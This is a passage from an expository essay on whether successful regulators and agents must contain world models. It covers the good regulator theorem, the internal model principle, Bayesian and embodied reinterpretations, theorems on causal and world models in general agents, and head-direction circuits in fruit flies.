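- Z, the outcome, which R and S determine together: Z = ψ(R, S).

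One could grade a regulator by how often the outcome is good. Conant and Ashby instead use the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = − the sum of p(z) log p(z) over all outcomes z

This is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes vary more. An *optimal* regulator makes it as small as possible.

Suppose a wine merchant must keep her wine at the right temperature, and cold, mild and hot days are equally common. The table gives ψ, the state of the wine, for each combination of weather and action.

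| Merchant's action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the storeroom | right | too warm | too warm |
| Open the windows | too cold | right | too warm |
| Run the cooler | too cold | too cold | right |
| Move the wine to a deep cellar | right | right | right |

On cold days she tosses a coin to decide between heating the storeroom and opening the windows. On mild days she opens the windows, and on hot days she runs the cooler. The wine is at the right temperature five times out of six and too cold the rest of the time, so the entropy is about 0.45. If she heats more often on cold days, the right temperature becomes even more common and the entropy falls, reaching zero when she always heats.

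The proof generalises this step. If a regulator's choices in some state of the system lead to two different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. So in any given state, all of an optimal regulator's choices lead to the same outcome. It can keep one choice for each state and drop the rest without changing any outcome. This leaves a function h that assigns one action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of the system.

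The merchant has several ways to reach zero entropy. She can heat on cold days, open the windows on mild ones and run the cooler on hot ones, so you can tell the weather from her actions. She can also toss a coin each day to choose between the action that suits the weather and using the cellar. Her action is then not a function of the weather, although the wine is always at the right temperature. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and are just as successful, but call them "unnecessarily complex". Finally, she can use the cellar every day. This policy is a constant function of the weather, so she can follow it without looking outside. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes the same point and concludes that it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model.

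Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the simplest optimal regulators respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Such a regulator can give the same response to several states, or even to all of them. It also does not have to preserve the system's dynamics, because the proof concerns single events and not how one state follows another. The theorem therefore does not support the much stronger claim in Conant and Ashby's summary, that a regulator which is as successful and simple as possible must be *isomorphic* to the system.

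### Criticisms and a repair

The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in non-standard ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. He instead proved his own guess at its core idea. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth identified a hidden assumption in the proof, that the regulator can choose its action by looking directly at S. A device that copies its input to its output would therefore count as a model, however complex the system. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes complaints that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose.

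Entropy is an odd measure of success, since a freezer that ruined the wine every day would score as well as the cellar. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a regulator that lets the streets fill with garbage because that is the one outcome it can guarantee. Others reply that "good" here only means good at keeping outcomes regular, and that a suitable choice of Z can often turn the pursuit of a valuable outcome into an entropy problem. These replies answer the objection about entropy, but not the ones about what counts as a model.

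People still cite the title as the result despite these criticisms. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an argument that uses the theorem to support machine consciousness, but accepts that the theorem shows a model "must be present" in every effective regulator.

Wentworth's repair comes closer to what the title promises. He first replaces low entropy with high expected utility and lets the regulator see only some data X that bear on S. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X). But a lookup table from data to actions could achieve this without computing a posterior, so he adds a memory. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and later receives a second input Y, which determines the task it faces. M must equal the posterior, up to a relabelling, if:

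- the regulator always acts optimally;
- M contains no more information than this requires;
- for any two different posteriors, some Y makes different actions best.

For example, suppose a woman reads a weather forecast in the morning, and in the evening a bookmaker offers her a bet on overnight rain at a price she could not foresee. A bet priced at 35 per cent is worth taking if the forecast gave a 40 per cent chance of rain, but not if it gave 30 per cent. She therefore has to remember the probability of rain and can forget the rest of the forecast.

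This constrains what information the regulator stores, but leaves open how its memory encodes the posterior. The third condition is also demanding. The wine merchant does not meet it, because with the cellar available, no belief about the weather changes what she should do. Theorems about agents with many goals develop the same idea further.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stronger result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies when a controller has to remove an error completely despite a disturbance it does not observe directly.

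Suppose a cruise control has to hold a car at a target speed while a steady tailwind pushes with unknown strength d. Let e be the excess speed and u the controller's braking effort, in units that make the equation simple:

rate of change of e = −e + d − u

If the controller brakes in proportion to the error (u = ke), the speed settles where e = d / (1 + k). With k = 9, the error is a tenth of the disturbance. A larger k shrinks the error but never removes it, because the controller would stop braking if there were no error.

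The remedy is an *integrator*, a component η that accumulates the error:

rate of change of η = e

u = ke + η

Now the system can settle only if e is zero, because otherwise η would keep changing. At that point η equals d. With no error coming in, the integrator's value stays constant, like the disturbance. In the principle, "internal model" refers to this shared rule of change, "stay the same".

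If the wind instead rises and falls as a sine wave, an integrator is not enough. When the error is zero, the controller receives no signal but still has to produce a braking effort that rises and falls with the wind. It therefore needs an oscillator that matches the wind's frequency and keeps running without input. Earlier errors set the size and timing of the oscillation.

Purdue University's *The Internal Model Principle* (2018), a teaching handout, derives a formula for the related task of following a reference signal:

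error = reference / (1 + plant × controller)

The *plant* is whatever is being controlled, such as the car. Each term depends on frequency. The system can follow a sine wave with no error only if the product in the denominator is infinite at that wave's frequency. An undamped oscillator's response grows without limit when it is driven at its own frequency, as an integrator's does when its input is constant. If the plant does not supply this response, the controller must.

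Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a general version for systems with finitely many states. He calls the source of the signals the *exosystem* and makes four assumptions:

- *Internal stability:* from any starting point, the whole system settles into a pattern that the exosystem drives.
- *Perfect regulation:* once the system has settled, the error is zero.
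- *Error feedback:* the controller responds only to errors, and runs on its own while there are none.
- *Detectability:* the controller's behaviour over time distinguishes all the states of the exosystem, even while the error is zero.

Under these assumptions, each state of the exosystem corresponds to a different controller state, and the two change in step. So the controller contains an isomorphic copy of the exosystem. Wonham also shows that we can drop the assumption of error feedback if regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters vary richly enough.

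This is good evidence for copying, but the controller copies only the pattern of a signal. An oscillator can cancel a sine wave whether it comes from gusts, ocean swell or an unbalanced wheel. In earlier work, Wonham himself called the exosystem a "convenient fiction" for describing the signals a controller has to handle. The result is therefore compatible with the view that only behaviour has to match, and detectability excludes hidden differences that the controller could not register.

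The principle also applies to Baltieri and Buckley's cruise control, whose generative model leaves out the wind. The controller accumulates errors, so it contains an integrator, which engineers count as an internal model of a steady wind. A machine can therefore have a model of something in the engineers' sense even when its generative model omits it.

Conant and Ashby thought controllers that wait for an error were inferior. In a cow, such a controller would react to cold air only after the blood had cooled, so they preferred regulators that sense the cause, as nerves in the skin do. But a controller fed only by errors can still remove the effect of a steady disturbance in the long run, as the integrator does. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, give the example of *E. coli*, which can follow a chemical gradient only because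 it adapts to step changes in concentration. Biologists use the internal model principle to work out what to look for in such cells. If a cell adapts perfectly to steps of any size, the principle suggests looking for an integrator inside it.

But most animals do not need perfect regulation. An animal that can tolerate a small error can do without the integrator by reacting strongly to errors, as the car with a large k does.

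### From being a model to having one

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) restate the principle and question two of its assumptions. The first is that the controller runs on its own once it has reached its target. A controller that must keep a noisy quantity within a margin cannot do this, because it has to keep reacting to the noise. The second is that, after settling, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this assumption hard to motivate, though the car with the integrator satisfies it, since each wind strength has one resting state. Without the second assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the whole settled system, including itself, where a model is a homomorphism onto the controller's states.

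They then invert this map. For each controller state, they collect all the states of the modelled system that map to it and interpret the controller state as a belief that the system is in one of them. In the four-state world that emits A, B, A, B, the states of a controller that alternates between two states would represent the belief that the world is in state 1 or 3, then the belief that it is in state 2 or 4, and so on. These beliefs update consistently, as in Bayesian filtering (tracking a changing hidden state from observations), but with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities.

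This filtering is very limited. The controller ignores its observations, because it runs on its own once it has settled. Its beliefs also never overlap, since each state of the world maps to only one controller state. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the engineers' notion of a model is a special case of the Bayesian one. Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris distinguish *being* a model, where a system's own workings mirror the target, from *having* a model, where its states encode beliefs about the target. The result shows that, in roughly these senses, a system that is a model also has one.

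The converse fails. Suppose a room warms by one degree each minute while a heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. A sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20, and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold", off after "warm", and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting at 19 degrees with the heater on, the system repeats four steps:

| Heater and temperature now | Next temperature | Next reading | Heater afterwards |
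|---|---|---|---|
| On, 19 | 20 | fine | on |
| On, 20 | 21 | warm | off |
| Off, 21 | 20 | fine | off |
| Off, 20 | 19 | cold | on |

At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, so the temperature alone does not determine the thermostat's state. The thermostat is therefore not a coarse-graining of the room. An observer can still read "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21.

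This thermostat also shows that control can require fewer internal states than prediction. It always keeps the room in the range from 19 to 21, but its state does not determine the next reading, which could be "fine" or "warm" while the heater is on. To predict every reading, it would need four internal states instead of two.

### Regulation as true belief

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every successful regulator in this way. The agent's state x determines its action, and x and the next sensor reading together determine its next state. Each action changes the environment's state y and produces a sensor reading. The agent and environment are both deterministic and change in discrete steps.

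The *good set* G contains the combinations (x, y) that count as success. For the thermostat, G contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21. The system can leave G from some of these combinations. If the heater is on at 21 degrees, the room will be at 22 a minute later. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of G that the system never leaves once it is inside, such as the four combinations in the table. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

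The observer now attributes beliefs and goals to the agent:

ψ(x) = all environment states y for which (x, y) is in R

φ(x) = all environment states y for which (x, y) is in G

In state x, the agent believes that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x), and its goal is met if the environment is in one of the states in φ(x). The belief map ψ is *consistent* if the belief attributed to the agent's next state includes every environment state that the agent's action could produce from a state in ψ(x) and that fits the new sensor reading. That belief may also include other states, so the agent is allowed to forget.

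For example, the thermostat's "on" state corresponds to the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20. After another minute of heating, the temperature must be 20 or 21, and if the sensor then reads "fine", it must be 20. The thermostat stays on, so its belief is still "19 or 20", which includes the true temperature but is less precise than the evidence allows.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem states that an agent regulates successfully exactly when the observer can attribute a consistent belief map on which the agent always believes its goal is met. The proof matches up the two descriptions:

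- The system never leaves R exactly when the beliefs update consistently. Both conditions require that, from any pair in R, the next environment state is one that the agent's next belief allows.
- R is non-empty exactly when some state of the agent has a belief that at least one environment state satisfies.
- R lies inside G exactly when every state that the agent believes possible meets its goal, so that ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x.

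As Virgo and colleagues say, the two maps are just R and G "in disguise", which is why their theorem needs so few assumptions. It requires only that the agent be a good regulator, so it covers agents that see only part of their environment. It also covers an animal that regulates only its own body temperature, and the beliefs the theorem assigns to such an animal are still about the environment. Extending the proof to random systems is not straightforward.

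### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop holding a door open has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. If that is true now, it will be true at the next step, so the belief never has to change. The environment and the attributed model may both be very complicated, but the doorstop never changes to track anything in the world. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously.

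A detective is at the other extreme. She looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects, choosing each step based on what she has learned. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to her should change with the evidence and reflect what she knows about the case. Virgo and colleagues explain the difference by how closely an agent is *intertwined* with its environment, but they do not yet have a measure of this. The thermostat falls in between, since the theorem attributes to it two beliefs that change as readings arrive.

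Researchers in artificial life have built many agents, such as Braitenberg's vehicles, that apparently do their tasks without a model. Randall Beer's simulated agents, shaped by artificial evolution, catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds by moving from side to side beneath them. If such agents can regulate without a model, they seem to refute any theorem that every good regulator must have one.

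The vehicles and Beer's agents do not refute Conant and Ashby's theorem, partly because it requires so little. The speeds of a vehicle's wheels are a function of the light at its sensors, which is all Conant and Ashby require of a model. Beer's agents have internal dynamics, so they may act differently at different times even when an object is in the same place. But the theorem applies to them only if they are the simplest regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy of outcomes, which nobody has shown.

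The internal model principle does not cover either kind of agent, because it assumes a controller that runs on its own once the error is gone. Both kinds of agent keep responding to their sensors while they succeed.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies at least to discrete-time versions of these agents, provided that they have a regulating set. A vehicle that remembers only its latest light readings supports only beliefs about which positions fit those readings. An agent whose state also depends on earlier readings, as those of Beer's agents do, could support richer beliefs. Virgo and colleagues place both between the doorstop and the detective, though they do not work out the beliefs of either. They answer the apparent counterexamples by saying that these agents do have models, though some may be trivial. A defender of model-free agents could accept this without giving up anything important.

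### Who supplies the model?

Virgo and colleagues describe the model as part of a *stance*, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which means a way of treating a system as an agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. One could try to remove the observer by studying all possible choices at once, or by using biology to define the goal as the organism's continued existence, but Virgo and colleagues leave both ideas for later work.

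The observer can't attribute just any beliefs to the thermostat. If she said it believes the temperature is 19 degrees whenever the heater is on and 21 whenever it is off, she would be attributing a false belief to it after a minute of heating from 19, when the room is at 20 and the heater is still on. The way the thermostat changes state rules out this interpretation, and in that sense a successful interpretation depends on a real pattern in the device.

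But the pattern does not determine what the beliefs are about. If we connect the same switch to a pump and a sensor that reports whether the water in a tank is low, fine or high, its two states become beliefs about water. The theorem allows an observer to attribute to the device a model of any environment in which it would succeed, even one it is not in.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the agent's inner structure, since the doorstop satisfies it with a single state. A regulator of the room's temperature needs at least two states, because a heater that is always on or always off will take the room out of range. This requirement follows from how the room behaves and can be derived without attributing beliefs to anything.

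This matters for Gładziejewski's view, which requires an inner structure that guides action through its resemblance to the world and can be wrong. While the system stays in its regulating set, the beliefs that the theorem attributes to it are true by construction. Much the same is true of the synchronisation map, which Virgo and colleagues cite as related to their work. An observer can attribute false beliefs only by choosing a model that differs from the actual environment. Finding out whether an animal has the structure Gładziejewski describes requires looking inside it, or changing its surroundings and seeing which responses fail.

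## Do broad competence and intervention require the true dynamics?

A thermostat that keeps a room warm will chill it if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the temperature drops further. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, argues that an agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need a model of which mechanism does what. The theorems in the previous section cannot show this, because they concern one goal in one unchanging environment. Newer theorems imply that agents that adapt to changed conditions or pursue many different goals must, in some sense, know how their environment works.

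### Two coins and one intervention

Suppose two fair coins, X and Y, agree on 90 per cent of tosses. X might cause Y, so that someone tosses X and Y matches the result with probability 0.9, or Y might cause X in the same way. Both models give two heads a probability of 0.45, two tails 0.45, and each mixed result 0.05, so observing any number of tosses can't show which model is correct.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. When someone places X heads up, Y lands heads with probability 0.9 if X causes Y, but with probability 0.5 if Y causes X, because in that case setting X does not affect Y.

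This is consistent with the view that only the predicted observations have to match, because behavioural equivalence compares what two systems produce *given the same actions*. If the agent can set X, the two models predict different observations after that action, so they are not equivalent. If the agent sets X to heads ten times and Y lands heads nine times, the data are about 40 times as probable if X causes Y as if Y causes X. An agent that can only watch the coins doesn't need to tell the two models apart. How much causal structure a model must get right therefore depends on what the agent can do, as with the hidden state that an agent could hold or reset.

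Watching someone else act may not be enough to learn what an intervention would do. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, constructs pairs of environments that produce identical records but respond differently to intervention. In one pair, a doctor treats half of her patients, all of whom recover, while none of the others do. In the first environment, the drug cures people, so treating everyone would save everyone. In the second, the doctor can tell who will recover anyway and treats only them, so treating everyone would still leave half the patients ill. An apprentice with only her records cannot tell which environment produced them.

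In another of Yu's examples, a learner watches a person who always takes an action with a reward of 1/2. A second action, which nobody has tried, has a reward of 1 in one of two possible environments and 0 in the other. A learner that has only watched must behave the same way in both environments, so in at least one of them its average reward will be at least 1/4 below the best possible. Trying the second action once removes this shortfall.

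### Adapting to changed conditions

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to enough interventions must have learned a causal model. In their setting, as Levine presents it, the agent makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on environmental variables that the decision does not affect. An experimenter can fix one of these variables, change it by some rule, or hide some of what the agent normally observes. The agent learns which change was made and chooses how to respond. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score.

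If the regret is at most δ after every such change, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects the score. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does, and the choices of an agent with zero regret determine the exact causal graph and probabilities. The theorem covers almost all environments of this type. The exceptions are coincidences such as exact ties.

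The proof uses the point at which an agent switches decisions to work out a probability in its environment. Suppose an old drug cures 30 per cent of all patients, while a new one cures an unknown fraction q of carriers of a certain gene and nobody else. An experimenter sets the share of carriers in a group and tells a doctor that share, but not who the carriers are. If the doctor switches to the new drug once the share passes one half, she is acting as if 0.5 × q = 0.3, so q is 0.6. If her choices are always optimal, 0.6 is also the true value. Repeating this with mixtures of different interventions recovers the other probabilities.

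An experimenter can use the same method to find out which coin causes which. The experimenter tells the agent that someone has set X to heads, then offers it a choice between a certain payment of 0.7 and a payment of 1 if Y lands heads. The agent should bet on Y if X causes Y, and take the certain payment otherwise.

The observer has to know what the agent wants, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, as with the woman who carries an umbrella as a walking stick. The theorem also assumes that the agent learns exactly what has changed, whereas an animal usually has to find out for itself.

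### Reading the dynamics off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees the current state. A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of *depth* n is a chain of n simple goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer a choice between chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

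The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent completes a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must complete it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but makes no other assumption about its training or design.

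Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.6, and the door then swings shut. The robot has to do one of two things:

- raise its left arm, then push the door 25 times and open it *at most* k times;
- raise its right arm, then push the door 25 times and open it *more than* k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can only bet on the more likely outcome with its first movement.

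| k | Probability of at most k openings | Probability of more than k | Best first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.27 | 0.73 | right arm |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.59 | right arm |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.42 | left arm |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.27 | left arm |

A perfect agent switches arms at k = 15. An observer who has never seen the door can therefore estimate the probability as 15/25, or 0.6, by setting the robot this task for every k from 0 to 25. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.3, the robot could switch at 14, 15 or 16, which would put the estimate between 0.56 and 0.64. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the observer recovers the whole transition rule.

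This extends Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, with k in place of the bookmaker's price. It also shows why the simulated bacterium could manage with false probabilities, since it faced only two comparisons. Each new either-or goal adds a comparison, and enough comparisons rule out all values except those close to the truth.

### How accurate the model must be

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that:

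|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The 25 pushes correspond to a goal of depth 51, because each push involves two sub-goals (pushing the closed door and getting the required result) and the first movement adds one more. For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound gives:

| Depth n | Trials | Largest error if δ = 0 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
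| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, it must act on accurate probabilities to keep up that rate on long enough goals. The theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof needs only about n either-or goals like the ones about the door.

Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 51 could be off by about 0.006, six times the true value. An agent may therefore be competent at moderately long goals while treating some rare transitions as impossible. This could matter a great deal to an animal if the rare event is an encounter with a predator.

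Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. This table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of the settings:

| Greatest goal depth used | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
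|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked, because the agents did well on average. Using goals deeper than 50 barely reduced the error further, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

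But these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model they had built from experience. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one as it became more capable.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next step. Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which lights a lamp with the same probability. An agent whose goal is to light a lamp can do no better than always press the left button, whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so the probability can't be inferred from its choices. The general proof likewise shows that the choices of any optimal agent with immediate goals would also be optimal in an environment where every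 action has the same effects, and in that environment any given outcome could have any probability.

Reaching a single distant destination eventually does not require any knowledge either, because in the environments the theorem covers, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach any given state. The agent needs accurate probabilities only when it has to compare one chain of uncertain events with another. Animals with simple tasks could therefore manage with simple models. The theorem does not apply to the light-seeking vehicle, which only corrects its present errors.

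Competence at many goals also doesn't require the causal knowledge needed to adapt to changed conditions. Suppose the two coins are part of the state the agent sees, and none of its actions can set either coin. Both causal models then give the same transition probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing which coin causes which. It would need that knowledge to keep succeeding without relearning if somebody fixed X at heads.

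### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. An agent may now choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin to decide which arm to raise would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

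Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice when the agent does not choose at random. The robot could choose between opening the door r times in a row and failing to open it s times in a row. If it prefers failing once (0.4) to opening the door twice in a row (0.36), P must be below 0.618. If it also prefers opening the door three times in a row (0.216) to failing twice in a row (0.16), P must be above 0.570, so these two choices are enough to confine P to a narrow range.

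The theorem also extends to worlds that the agent can't fully observe, which are the usual subject of predictive processing. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the actual states of the world, whether or not the agent can see them. A robot that can't tell whether the door has opened can still raise the correct arm. After that, the best policy in the proof is to act at random forever, because with unlimited time the robot will push the door as often as necessary, though it may never know that it has succeeded.

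The robot's first movement is therefore the only sign that it knows anything about the door. The theorem also leaves open how a robot that cannot detect the door's movements would learn how often the door opens. Evolution or a designer might have to supply that frequency. Cifuentes adds that the result could fail if slower successes counted for less.

Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals concern observations instead. This matters more for the representation debate than the extension itself, because an agent has to track hidden differences only if its success depends on them. If animals' success eventually shows up in what they sense, as hunger and injury do, their goals are closer to goals about observations. We don't yet know which probabilities one could recover from an agent with such goals.

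### Competence in pieces

Large environments make the theorem's main premise hard to satisfy, because small shortfalls accumulate. An agent that completes each sub-goal 99 per cent as reliably as the best possible agent completes a chain of 50 about 61 per cent as reliably, and a chain of 500 less than 1 per cent as reliably. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a general version for agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state. For any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent of this kind exceeds that rate on some goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is conditional, so it remains true, but considering longer goals can't make its error bound arbitrarily small for such an agent.

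Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. In the door example, their test would offer the robot a choice between exactly r openings and exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers 15 openings to 14 and also prefers 15 to 16, which places P between 0.577 and 0.615. If the agent's failure rate on goals of this kind is δ, with δ below one half, then after m trials:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

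With 25 trials and a perfect agent, the new bound limits the error to at most 0.02, compared with 0.1 under the earlier bound. The new bound is tighter partly because it covers only fairly competent agents, since Richens and colleagues also find that the error falls roughly as 1/n when δ is very small. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the second term of the new bound is about 0.03, and more trials don't reduce it.

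The procedure requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. It certifies a transition only if the true value lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so it is unsurprising that certified estimates are accurate. Engineers can therefore use it to audit an agent in a simulator whose dynamics they know, but not to discover the dynamics from the agent.

In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues used a maze with 625 squares. The agent reliably found a near-optimal route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to reach a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. This agent also planned with an explicit model built from limited experience.

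Lu and colleagues further argue that when an agent does badly in some area, its behaviour there also fits a wrong model. If a man always takes the left-hand lift although the right-hand one is faster, an observer who assumed he was competent would conclude that the left-hand lift was faster. They also show how wrong such a model must be. If a perfect agent always achieves certain goals of depth 10 and this agent achieves them less than half the time, any model under which the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible must get the transition probabilities wrong for some action in some state. If the whole error falls on a single probability, that probability is off by more than 0.02.

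The proof assumes that a charitable model exists, and one usually does. If the goals concern only states, every policy is equally good under a model in which actions make no difference.

One could instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure then recovers that model, whether it is true or false. The assumption would allow for misrepresentation, which the synchronisation map and the theorem of Virgo and colleagues could not easily accommodate. But it presupposes that the agent has a model, which Hutto and Myin, among others, deny.

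### What the policy contains

Researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a policy contains a world model only in the sense that an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from it, to within the stated error. The policy here is the complete list of what the agent would do for every goal and history.

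An agent's policy can determine the environment's probabilities even if the agent never calculates them and no part of it stands for them. A robot's memory might hold only a table listing the right action for each combination of goal and history. Its policy would determine the door's probability as well as any planner's does, but the number 0.6 would appear nowhere in the table. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Levine likewise notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the causal model internally.

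There is a good argument that no brain could hold such a table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that can handle all of them must work out its choices from something more compact. This makes some kind of internal structure likely, but the agent need not store the transition probabilities themselves. Any quantities from which one could calculate them would also do.

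The theorem is also compatible with Ramstead and colleagues' view that an organism enacts its generative model, since a policy is a pattern of behaviour. The theorem does not establish the inner resemblance that Gładziejewski's account requires.

Finally, the main theorem takes the set of states as given. The agent sees the states, its goals refer to them, and the observer uses the same list to work out the probabilities. In the notation of the first section, the theorem shows that T′ must be close to T when S′ is already the same as S. The copying view and the behavioural view differ over hidden states, but in this setting the states are the observations, so getting the dynamics right is the same as predicting the observations correctly after every action. Defenders of either view can therefore accept the theorem. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that false models are good enough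 for agents in general, since an agent that has to succeed at many long and varied goals can't be far wrong about the probabilities on which those goals depend.

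## What brains and trained networks have been found to contain

The theorems in the last few sections let us infer what an agent must know from how well it performs. To find out what an animal or a network contains, experimenters have to record its inner activity, alter that activity, or put it in surroundings where rival models would lead to different behaviour. They have done all three, and the results do not all support the same conclusion.

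### A compass in the fly

A fruit fly's brain contains a ring-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. Each neuron of a certain class sends branches into one wedge of the ring. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held flies' heads still under a microscope while the flies walked on a floating ball inside a curved display. The display turned whenever a fly turned. In all 15 flies that saw a single vertical stripe, one patch of the ring was active at a time, and this "bump" moved round the ring as the fly turned.

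The bump is not an image of the scene, since a display with many features produced one bump about as wide as the one the stripe produced (85 degrees against 82), and so did a display with two identical stripes. In darkness the bump followed the fly's own turning, though its error grew over time. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump stayed at the position for the fly's last heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds.

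Neighbouring wedges correspond to neighbouring headings, and the ring closes on itself as headings do. This structural similarity is loose, because the ring preserves which headings are next to each other but not the exact angles between them. The display covered only 270 degrees, but as the stripe crossed it, the bump went round the full 360 degrees of the ring, so moving the stripe by 90 degrees moved the bump by about 120. The wedge that corresponded to a given heading also differed between flies, and occasionally between trials with the same fly.

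These recordings could not show whether the neurons hold the heading or only reflect activity elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, made the neurons sensitive to light and shone a laser on one part of the ring. A new bump grew there and the old one disappeared. When they switched the laser off, the new bump settled at a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted gradually to nearby wedges. A *ring attractor* should behave this way. It is a circuit in which each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest, so that only one bump survives but it can rest anywhere on the ring.

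So these neurons are part of the mechanism that keeps track of heading. But overwriting the bump did not significantly change how the flies flew, so it was unclear whether they steer by it. Later experiments on walking flies suggest that they do. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), a brief chemical stimulus made the bump jump while a fly was holding a steady course. The fly typically soon made a turn that moved the bump back towards its old position, and in 40 per cent of trials the bump returned there. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024) describes a second bump, in another part of the brain, which seems to mark the direction the fly wants to go. Moving this bump between two positions was expected to make the flies switch between headings about 180 degrees apart, and the headings they held differed by 166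 degrees on average.

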